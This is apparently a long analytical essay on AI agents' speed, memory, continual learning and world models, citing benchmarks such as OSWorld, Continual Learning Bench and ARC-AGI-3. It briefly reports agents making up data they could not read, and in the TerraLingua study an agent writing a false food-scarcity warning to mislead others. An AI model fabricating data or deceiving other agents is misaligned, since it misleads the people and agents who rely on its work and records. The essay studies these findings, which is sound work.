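A rough figure for the standard speed comes from the marketing blog Build Fast with AI, which puts Claude Opus 4.7 at about 61 tokens a second. That is about seven times the rate of human thought, and a 2.5-fold speedup would make it about 18 times. The comparison is also approximate because the model can use up to 35 percent more tokens than its predecessor for the same text.

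### From tokens to finished tasks

An agent that writes 12 times as fast as a person thinks may not finish a task 12 times sooner, because the time also depends on how many tokens it uses. On METR's software tasks that take a person about an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 17 minutes, so the agent is between three and four times as fast as the person. A million tokens take about 2 hours and 47 minutes, nearly three times as long as the person. The table gives the speeds, in tokens a second, that a copy would need if it did nothing but write.

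| Tokens used on a one-hour task | To match a person | To be 10 times faster | To be 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28 | 280 | 2,800 |
| 1 million | 280 | 2,800 | 28,000 |

An owner can speed up an agent by making it write faster or write less. Several copies could also work on different parts of a task at the same time, if the task divides well.

Waiting imposes a separate limit, which engineers calculate with *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of a job runs s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

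overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a 40-hour job consists of 32 hours of thinking and 8 hours of waiting for programs to run, colleagues to reply or a laboratory to send results. A copy that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the thinking in 38 minutes but still waits 8 hours. The whole job takes it about 8 hours and 38 minutes, which is 4.6 times as fast as a person. Even if thinking took no time, the copy would be only 5 times as fast. A copy could do a job 100 times as fast only if waiting took up less than 1 percent of the original time.

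Waiting for a person to check the work also limits the speedup. If a person spends ten minutes checking each hour's worth of work, as in the previous section's example, the work gets done at most six times faster, even if the agent finishes instantly.

The law assumes that waiting time stays the same, though an owner may be able to shorten it. An agent whose colleagues are other copies gets replies in seconds, and faster computers can shorten software tests, but a cell culture takes as long to grow as before. A copy can do other work while it waits, but this doesn't finish the first job any sooner.

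### Measured task times

In the first careful measurements of agents using ordinary desktop programs, tasks that take a person a few minutes could take an agent tens of minutes. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading agents on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate programs such as a spreadsheet or an email client. An agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills should manage in under 30 seconds.

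The delay came from the models. Taking screenshots, clicking and typing took only about 1 to 3 percent of the time. For each action, an agent sent its whole history to a model to plan the step, then usually called a model again to judge the plan or the result. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as early ones because the history kept growing. Abhyankar and colleagues separately compared the steps taken by 16 agents with the shortest routes that people could find, and even the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

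Agents have since become much faster. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 50 OSWorld tasks under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra, on a setting that limits its reasoning, scored 90.8 percent and averaged 90 seconds per task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a harder successor to the test, reports that people take a median of about two minutes on the original tasks. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and one figure is an average while the other is a median, but the best agents now seem to be about as fast as people on short desktop tasks, or slightly faster.

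AI agents have a larger lead on longer tasks. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people a median of 1.6 hours. On a subset of them, Astra took an average of 15 minutes on a higher reasoning setting and 21 minutes on the highest. That is roughly five or six times faster, by the same imperfect comparison. But its scores of 75 and 77 percent include partial credit, and a nearly finished task, such as an expense claim, can still be useless. In the original tests of OSWorld 2.0, the best agent earned 54.8 percent with partial credit but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks.

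The fastest agents mostly wrote little. Astra wrote about 1,600 tokens per short task in 90 seconds, or only 18 tokens a second, roughly twice the speed of human thought. When it wasn't writing, it was presumably reading screenshots, sending requests or waiting. Claude Sonnet 5 got the same score but wrote 3.5 times as many tokens and took 141 seconds. Planning several actions at once also saved time. When Aggarwal and colleagues allowed Astra only one action per reply, its average time on the highest reasoning setting rose from 127 to 183 seconds, and its score didn't change.

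Thinking less can make an agent slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on its low reasoning setting and 268 on medium, although it wrote more than twice as much on medium. On the low setting it kept repeating actions that didn't work.

The same researchers also tried to reduce the waiting by building a faster connection between agent and computer, which cut the time spent processing actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. By Amdahl's law, tasks should have finished about 12 seconds sooner, but Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. The agent now received screenshots before programs had finished responding. After opening a "Save As" window, for example, it saw no window and had to look again nearly six seconds later. The models had never trained on computers that responded so quickly. Faster tools may therefore bring little benefit until developers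 train agents to use them.

Agents do better when they can write programs instead of working through the screen. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page, to agents and to professionals hired online. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even the design tasks. On tasks that both sides completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. This comparison favours the agents because it leaves out the work they got wrong, and their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than people's. Some agents made up data they couldn't read. Professionals who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7 percent more slowly than those who used none, partly because they had to check and correct the results, while those who used AI for single steps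 worked 24.3 percent faster.

In at least one test, AI agents were both faster and more accurate than people. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) used 30 questions about documents to compare three AI models with three people who had helped build the benchmark. When given the relevant pages, the agents averaged 71 percent correct, compared with 51 percent for the people, and took a little over a quarter of the time. When the agents received the pages already converted to text, they were about nine times as fast as the people.

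### Which version of "10 to 100 times" holds

Amodei's range is realistic for reading and writing. A model can process many tokens of existing text at the same time, so it reads much faster than it writes. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes two minutes to read a 500-word page, about 60 times the two seconds that Amodei's footnote gives for a model. Typing that page at 40 words a minute takes over 12 minutes, nearly 40 times the model's 20 seconds. Current models are only around the bottom of his range when compared with silent human thought, and some reach it only in a paid fast mode.

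The measurements suggest that an agent finishes longer computer tasks and questions about documents roughly four to nine times as fast as a person, when the agent succeeds. On short tasks with a mouse and keyboard, they suggest little or no speedup. Some jobs must exceed this range, such as summarising a long report that a person would need a day to read. But a forecaster who multiplies the number of copies by 50 or 100 to estimate a workforce's output is assuming that the copies finish work as fast as they read and write.

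The speedup could grow quickly. Dean expects AI researchers at the end of 2027 to think at 500 words a second, which he counts as 50 times human speed. At that rate, about 670 tokens a second, an agent would finish the one-hour software task in two and a half minutes if it needs 100,000 tokens, or 25 minutes if it needs a million. That is between 2.4 and 24 times faster than a person. To reach even the higher figure on most tasks, agents would have to use fewer tokens, and recent progress on desktop tasks suggests they can learn to do so fairly fast. Faster thinking would do little for a biologist's job, where much of the week is spent waiting for experiments.

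## Whether agents can keep and share what they learn

An agent that finishes tasks five times as fast as a person loses much of that lead if it has to relearn the job every morning. Patel thinks language models are in this position, which is his main reason for not expecting them to hold whole jobs soon. Whether he is right depends partly on where an agent can store what it learns. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional work, describes one step of learning as

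(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is anything the harness stores outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures, e is the latest experience, and U is the method that turns experience into a lasting change. Experience at work changes a person's brain, which corresponds to θ, but the agents in this year's main tests changed only s.

### Memory outside the weights

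The simplest way for an agent to remember something is to leave it in the context window, where the model can look up any earlier detail in its original wording. But the window eventually fills, and the agent may not use a fact even while it is there. In a pilot experiment for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that demonstrably had the right fact in context failed to act on it 45 to 53 percent of the time. The rate probably varies a good deal with the model and the task, but this kind of failure matters for every method in this group, because they all work by putting text into the window.

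Summarising an agent's context makes room for new text. In a system that Waites built, a second program pauses the agent when its token count passes a threshold, has another model summarise the context, replaces the context with the summary and lets the agent resume. Each round loses some information. If each summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping an important detail, the detail would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rounds. Waites gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport but drop the gambling problem, so the chatbot no longer has that warning when the person asks for betting tips. Waites recommends *pinning*, or marking passages that the system must carry over word for word. Pinning works well when somebody can tell in advance which passages will matter.

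An agent can also write its own notes and read them at the start of the next session. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich reports that in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment with a group of agents, such notes kept conclusions but left out the doubts and reasoning behind them. In a later session, an agent would read that a document had been checked thoroughly but could not tell how thorough the check had been. Notes also help only if the agent reads them. In *Sleeping Machines*, a developer describes an agent that tried four wrong fixes in turn and then went back to the first as if it were new. Reading a list of failed fixes would have prevented this.

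A searchable store can hold far more than the context window because the harness loads only the entries that seem relevant. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) divides such a store into four parts: the storage format, the step that extracts information from experience, the search, and the maintenance of old entries. Each part can fail separately. Suppose an agent records that a client wants invoices every quarter. The extraction step might leave out which client, a later search for "billing schedule" might miss the entry, or the entry might remain unchanged after the client switches to monthly invoices.

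No single memory design yet works well for every task. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with using a long context, which remained highly competitive. Searchable stores did well on work that depended on knowledge, while stored procedures were more useful for carrying out tasks that resembled earlier ones. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory systems designed to recall facts from chats transfer poorly to programming and using the web.

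More memory can make an agent perform worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly consolidated its written memory. The memory helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than it would have with no memory. According to the survey, the damage depended on how much the model had written, not on any single bad note. An employer therefore can't assume that an agent with a year of notes is better than one with a month of notes.

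### Changing the weights

Retraining on records of past work would avoid the limits of the context window. A developer would collect the records, select the good ones and adjust the weights as in ordinary training. The agent would then need no notes about what it had learned from them. But the same weights produce all of the model's skills, and researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier. A substantial loss of this kind is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

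A little calculus shows why it happens. Training on task A moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on A fastest. For a small step of size η, the effect on some other task B is approximately

change in B's error = −η × (gA · gB)

The gradient gA lists, for each weight, how much the error on A would rise if that weight increased slightly, and gB does the same for B. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Practising A also improves B if the sum is positive, but makes B worse if it is negative. The training error won't show this harm, because all the training examples come from A. If an agent spends a month on one company's accounts, retraining it on that month's examples could make it better at those accounts and worse at, say, chemistry.

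A developer can reduce the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones, penalising changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on, or freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Large developers are well placed to mix in old examples, since they still have their old training data. But a general model has so many skills that nobody can check them all after every update.

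*Test-time training* updates a model while it is in use. The system trains on the text it is processing, for example by predicting the next token, and adjusts its weights or a small adaptive memory. This counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes for later sessions. Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in late 2025, treats a network as several learning processes that update at different rates, so that the fast ones can absorb new material while the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

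Even if forgetting were solved, giving each copy its own weights would make copies much more expensive to run, because a batch could no longer share one set. In the *How To Scale Your Model* example of 64 copies of a 13-billion-weight model, separate weights would fill more than 1.6 terabytes, and reading them all would cut total output from about 3,760 tokens a second to about 240, the same as a single copy produces. Sharing the model and giving each copy a small set of extra weights would avoid most of this loss in output. If each copy's extra weights were 1 percent of the model's size, total output would fall by only about 13 percent.

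### Whether agents improve with practice

Memory benchmarks have usually tested recall. MemoryAgentBench, one of the broader ones, covers accurate retrieval, learning during the test, understanding long texts and selectively forgetting facts that have changed (*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, 2026). But *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that models get nearly perfect scores on many fixed tests without having to carry anything over from one problem to the next. To find out whether an agent learns on the job, researchers have to compare it with the same agent without its experience.

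*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using six sequences of related problems, each with a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so an agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so the agent also has to discard some of what it has learned.

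Each agent went through the sequences with its experience and also tackled the same problems from a fresh start. The researchers then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent averages 40 points out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 remaining points, or 25 percent. The table gives the results for two of the models.

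| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% (± 3.6) | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (± 5.7) | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model keeps updated | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% (± 3.4) | $31.50 |
| Mem0, a searchable store | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
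| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts long histories | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model keeps updated | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |

All of these agents learned something. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats purpose-built memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and for the notepad with these two models, but Mem0 tied with the whole history on GPT-5.4, and the difference for Claude Code was too small to tell which did better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the whole history, at 9.4 percent against 6.2.

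A gain of 25 percent is also better than it sounds, because the maximum assumes a perfect score on every problem, including the early ones, before anyone could have discovered the pattern. But the agents made mistakes that a good employee would avoid. They kept early wrong beliefs after feedback had contradicted them, and some lost most of what they had learned when conditions changed. On a series of disease studies they learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed that the pattern was learnable.

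One of the sequences tests whether an agent can keep track of something it can't currently observe. Over 90 radio scans, the agent has to map all the transmitters in a frequency band, including some that fall silent for long periods. Its score on each scan depends on how closely its map of occupied frequencies matches the true one, so it needs to remember silent transmitters from earlier scans and list them as present but inactive. The leading system improved steadily as its map filled in. But it could consult the full text of the earlier scans, so the result shows that it could combine evidence from a long record, which is easier than remembering the map without one.

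The October benchmark, *Continual Learning Exam*, is closer to a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one role. In one task, an engineer reviews the fixes available for an old chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets security approval and writes a notice to customers about chips already sold. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its saved memories and skills across all 120 tasks. After failing an assignment, it is told which broad category of requirements it missed and may resubmit once.

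The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. These figures look low partly because a task ends at the first failed assignment, and the assignments not reached count against the score. The agent passed 286 assignments and failed one in each of the 92 tasks it didn't complete, so it passed about 76 percent of the 378 it reached. An assignment has 27 criteria on average, and missing one means failing. An agent that met each criterion with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, would also pass about 76 percent of assignments.

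This is evidence that a very good agent can't yet be trusted to do a chain of demanding work unsupervised, but the pass rate doesn't measure how much the agent learned. A skilled agent with no memory could do well by rereading the files from earlier assignments. The second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness, but part of that improvement may come from having another try.

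Commercial agents now include memory between sessions. *Continual Learning Exam* describes how Claude Cowork and Codex follow set routines for saving memories and skills, though the agent can choose what to keep within them. Kozobarich notes that major AI companies have begun to add memory reviews between sessions. Independent evidence on these features is still limited. Asawa's team ran Claude Code and Codex in one continuous conversation per task, so those results mostly measure compaction. The team also didn't test any method that updates the model's weights.

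### Passing a lesson to other copies

If an agent can put a discovery into words, it can share it with a thousand copies in seconds. For example, one agent might need a dozen queries to find out that electronics prices are in cents, and every other copy could then skip those queries. An owner can also start new copies from an experienced agent's whole context.

Combining experience is harder than copying it. If a million copies each wrote one 500-token lesson a day, they would produce 500 million tokens a day, enough to fill a million-token context window 500 times. Some system would have to choose which lessons each copy reads, and it would have all the problems of searchable stores.

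Some lessons are also hard to write down, such as a video editor's sense of which moments will hold an audience. An agent could pass on a hundred accepted and rejected clips instead of a rule. A model needs retraining when the lesson depends on more examples than fit in its context window, or when the model is given good advice and still doesn't follow it.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether agents use one another's writing. The researchers put 20 agents on a grid, where they had to find food, could reproduce, and died after at most 100 steps. Agents could leave texts, which the study calls artifacts, for others to read, edit or destroy. In one version of the world, agents could write artifacts but not perceive them.

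When agents could read earlier artifacts, they built on them. Notes about first meetings led to ideas for joint projects, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and eventually to a master plan. Some chains grew to well over a hundred artifacts. When agents couldn't read earlier artifacts, the chains stayed short, and the groups had the least collective memory and division of labour of any version. Kozobarich concludes that written artifacts matter only when others reuse them.

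The results support that reading for collective memory, but groups that couldn't read artifacts survived longer, for an average of 2,251 steps against 1,671 for groups that could. The researchers think the agents coped better because they had less to process. Agents that saw the last 20 steps of their own history instead of only the latest one also died out sooner, after an average of 755 steps. These agents ran on a fairly small model with 32 billion weights, so a stronger model might well handle the extra information better. Each version also had only five runs, and another language model judged much of the behaviour.

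An agent that trusts shared notes can also pick up false ones. In TerraLingua, one agent wrote a warning that food was scarce in the south so that the others would leave it a clear path. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied this danger systematically. They named it after the *Mandela effect*, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions and 13 models, in these steps:

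1. The agent answers a question alone.
2. Other agents argue for a particular wrong answer and offer plausible but false evidence.
3. The agent answers again, either immediately or in a new session where it sees only its own summary of the discussion.

The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for four of the models.

| Model | Immediately after the discussion | In a new session, from the summary |
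|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

In most models, the false belief weakened once the discussion was no longer visible. In the small Llama model it grew stronger, presumably because the summary stated the false answer without the surrounding argument. These models are old, and the differences between them suggest that better ones may resist group pressure much more. The effect levelled off at only about seven agents. Telling GPT-4o to rely on its own knowledge first and to demand good reasons for changing its mind cut its immediate rate from 46 to 18 percent.

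Xu and colleagues also tried to train the weakness away. After they trained Llama only on examples of resisting false claims, it resisted them much better but also rejected true ones. When the other agents gave the correct answer, it went wrong on 38.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The researchers caught this side effect of the narrow training because they had tested for it. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced the figure to 1.1 percent and kept most of the resistance.

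Patel's automated firm would go further and merge its copies' learning directly into one set of weights. Merging can fail even in a toy network that multiplies two weights. Suppose both weights equal 1 and the correct output is 2. One copy learns the answer by doubling the first weight, and another by doubling the second. Adding both changes together gives 2 × 2 = 4, and averaging them gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, because each change was correct only if the other weight stayed the same. Averaging also weakens what only a few copies learn. If one copy in a thousand learns something useful, the average contains that change at a thousandth of its size.

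Developers avoid this problem in ordinary training by keeping the copies identical. Many chips process different examples using the same weights, pool their adjustments after each small step, and continue from the same updated weights. Doing this with agents at work would mean constantly sending back their experience. It would be simpler to retrain the model each week on pooled records from all the copies, as a co-author of AI 2027 suggested. This needs no merging, but the model might still forget some of what it had learned. Customers would also have to let the developer keep their data, and the developer would need a way to tell which records show good work. The updated model would be a single generalist, so Hanson's objection that a specialist may do each job better would still apply.

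### How much of the critics' claim holds

When a session ends, a copy's weights retain nothing it learned, and Perrier and Bennett point out that an external memory doesn't change that. An employer has less reason to care where the learning is stored, because agents with a record of their earlier work measurably outperform the same agents without it. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that agents can't learn on the job at all.

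Text seems to be an adequate substitute when the lesson is a fact, a convention or a procedure, and the record is short enough to keep whole. That covers a lot of office work. Keeping everything in context also did at least as well as most of the cleverer methods, which fits Amodei's guess that learning in context might be enough. But the sequences in Asawa's benchmark contain only tens of problems, and six months of experience would not fit in a context window. An agent that has to compress its experience depends on summaries, notes and searches that leave out doubts, keep outdated facts and sometimes make it perform worse than an agent with no memory. Patel's objection is strongest for jobs where people keep getting better for years.

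A longer version of the same comparison could settle much of this. Researchers could give an agent several hundred assignments in a job that depends on judgement, such as editing Patel's podcast, with the same feedback that a new human editor gets. They would compare the agent with that editor, a fresh copy, and a fresh copy that had the experienced agent's notes. If the agent kept pace with the person, Patel would be wrong about the limits of present methods. If it stopped improving after the first few dozen assignments while the person continued, he would be right. If the fresh copy with the notes did as well as the experienced agent, the owner could give a million copies the same skill without retraining. Tests of methods that change the weights would also need to measure the model's other skills before and after, because learning to edit podcasts could make it forget some of its chemistry.

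## Whether agents hold a stable model of the world

An agent can have a complete record of a job and still be wrong about the current situation. A stockroom agent with every delivery and sale in its context window might report 40 boxes on a shelf when there are 30, or fail to foresee that moving a pallet will block the fire exit. Researchers have spent several years testing critics' claim that language models lack a proper world model.

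### Two meanings of the term

In the first sense, a world model is an internal representation that tracks a situation. A network computes huge numbers of intermediate values, called *activations*, as it processes text, and some pattern in them may correspond to the number of boxes on the shelf. In the second sense, which is LeCun's, a world model is a separate component that a planner consults before acting:

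predicted next state = f(present state, proposed action)

Here f is the world model. A chess player who always knows where the pieces stand has a world model in the first sense, and one who also works out the position after each candidate move has something like one in the second sense.

A *stable* model must also stay correct over a long interaction and under changes that shouldn't matter, such as taking an unusual route to the same place.

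### A board inside a network

The best-known evidence for the first kind of world model comes from Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on game records. They chose Othello because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games to memorise. The network had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It learned to continue a list such as "D3, C5, F6" with a legal move, although the researchers never gave it the rules or told it that there was a board.

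The researchers used *probes* to test whether the network kept track of the board anyway. A probe is a much smaller network that is trained to predict, from the original network's activations, whether each square is black, white or empty. If it succeeds on new games, the activations must contain the position. But a probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations as if a disc had changed colour. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

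*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that even a probe that only adds up weighted activations can read the Othello board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy using a method that didn't require labelled positions.

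Learning to predict the next token can therefore produce a world model in the first sense. The experiment has little bearing on the second sense. A program picked the moves in the main training set at random from the legal ones, so training did not reward the network for looking ahead.

### Why good prediction is not enough

A network can also predict very well and know almost nothing about the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model has recovered such a world if, after every sequence s that leads to a state q,

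continuations the model would produce after s = continuations the rules allow from q

They prove that perfect prediction of legal next tokens guarantees this, and show that nearly perfect prediction guarantees very little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, two players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns only fill up near the end.

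Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes sequences that end in different states and checks whether the model can tell them apart.

They applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn that the networks predicted was legal, and they usually found the shortest route. Yet they did badly on the new tests. When the researchers drew the street map that the networks' answers implied, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also coped badly with detours. (The researchers didn't close any streets. They replaced some of the network's turns with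 other legal ones, as if the driver had missed a turning.)

Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reported that one of these networks contained a good map. The network had been trained on random journeys, and the current intersection could be read from its activations with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. The network also used this information. When the researchers edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in 93 percent of 200 trials, and it never chose that turn without the edit.

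The network made mistakes when it lost track of the taxi's position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in the same activations, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger. The network may then propose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Most such slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, and the network can use its record of recent positions to recover. The serious errors tend to occur when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 percent of training situations were like this, compared with 5.4 percent in one of the tests.

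Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. More than a quarter of detours still failed, so losing track of position may not be the network's only problem. A network trained on random journeys also tends to wander.

The compression test gave misleading results for this network. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and the network correctly placed both routes in every pair at the same intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The test's long continuations were taking the network into the unfamiliar situations where it lost track of its location.

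But the original verdict seems right for networks trained only on shortest routes. Their activations reliably identified just 12.7 percent of intersections, and they completed none of the detours. Random journeys presumably teach the map better because they include many wrong turns, whereas a network trained only on shortest routes can do well on those routes without representing the streets around them.

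### Orbits without gravity

A related experiment asks whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new question. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. An ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but not what would happen if a second star drifted past.

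In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and a partly different team trained a network to predict orbits, then gave it a small amount of data on a related task, working out the forces, to see how it extrapolated. They call this test an *inductive bias probe*. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to fill in the rest correctly. The network predicted orbits well but did not recover the force law. The team also found that networks that did better on such probes did better when retrained for new tasks in the same world. This would matter to an employer, since a worker who has learned how a business works should be able to answer new questions about it.

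### What small networks can show about large ones

These experiments show what training on prediction can produce and how it can fail, but they are weaker evidence about how often today's best models fail. The taxi network learned only from directions and had to produce each turn immediately. A current agent has learned from a vast range of text, can reason before it acts, and can keep notes, draw a map, or write a program to check its position.

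Some of the lessons probably carry over. A failed task doesn't establish that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it may have an accurate map but lose track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues cite Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models formed suitable representations from the text they were given but sometimes failed to use them. The taxi results also suggest looking for errors late in unusual tasks, because a benchmark of short, typical problems would miss them.

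### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether frontier models can work out how a new environment behaves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, designed so that language and outside knowledge don't help. An agent sees a grid and has a few controls. It has to discover what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Later levels can add complications, such as the guards and moving patrols in one maze.

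The score depends on how many actions an agent uses compared with people. An agent might eventually solve a level by trying everything, but one that understands the rules can predict what most actions would do without trying them. Using few actions is therefore reasonable evidence of a world model, unlike correctly answering an ordinary exam question.

People can solve every environment, but OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

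Scores rose very quickly during 2026.

| Date | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with fuller memory | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

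The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier work an agent can access. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of this history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol's score almost tripled and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens. The Provider Adapter gives a model similar features designed by its developer.

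People often compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's official 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison, which TNW's own coverage had also made, changes both the model and the harness. On the standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, a large improvement in the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that changing only the harness raised Astra's score at its highest reasoning setting from 62.7 to 98.6 percent.

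The reasoning setting also made little difference on the Provider Adapter. Astra's scores there ranged only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent across settings, compared with 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard harness. The 96.7 percent score came with reasoning turned off. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the fuller record of the conversation probably accounted for most of the gain.

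Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness compares developers more fairly and tests more strictly whether a model can write down everything it needs to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games that way. But an owner who wants a million agents would give all of them the better harness, so the higher score is a better guide to what those agents could do. The difference between the scores also suggests that much of an agent's world model is in the text it works from. Astra's weights were the same in both cases, but its picture of a game was much less reliable when it had to rebuild it from notes at every turn.

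Astra's efficiency was perhaps more impressive than its score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as a baseline. At its highest reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI for some time.

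### Models that agents write for themselves

Marcus wants AI systems to hold facts in an explicit form that they can inspect and update, and Astra did something close to this in its notes. In one it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Other notes listed the lengths of moving parts or a sequence of changes to make. Earlier models also kept notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

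In a separate test, Astra could write and run programs. For the maze with the guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, then one that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared those predictions with what happened in the game. Together the programs did much of what LeCun asks of a planner. They represented the present state, predicted the results of actions, searched for a good sequence of actions and corrected the model when it was wrong. Astra was therefore using a world model in the second sense, which it had built in ordinary code.

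This weakens the claim that language models can't plan with a world model, but it doesn't address much of LeCun's concern. The games use a small grid and rules that never involve chance, so a few short programs can represent everything that matters. Nobody can write an equally short program for a crowded kitchen, which is why LeCun wants a network to learn its own abstract predictions from video and physical interaction.

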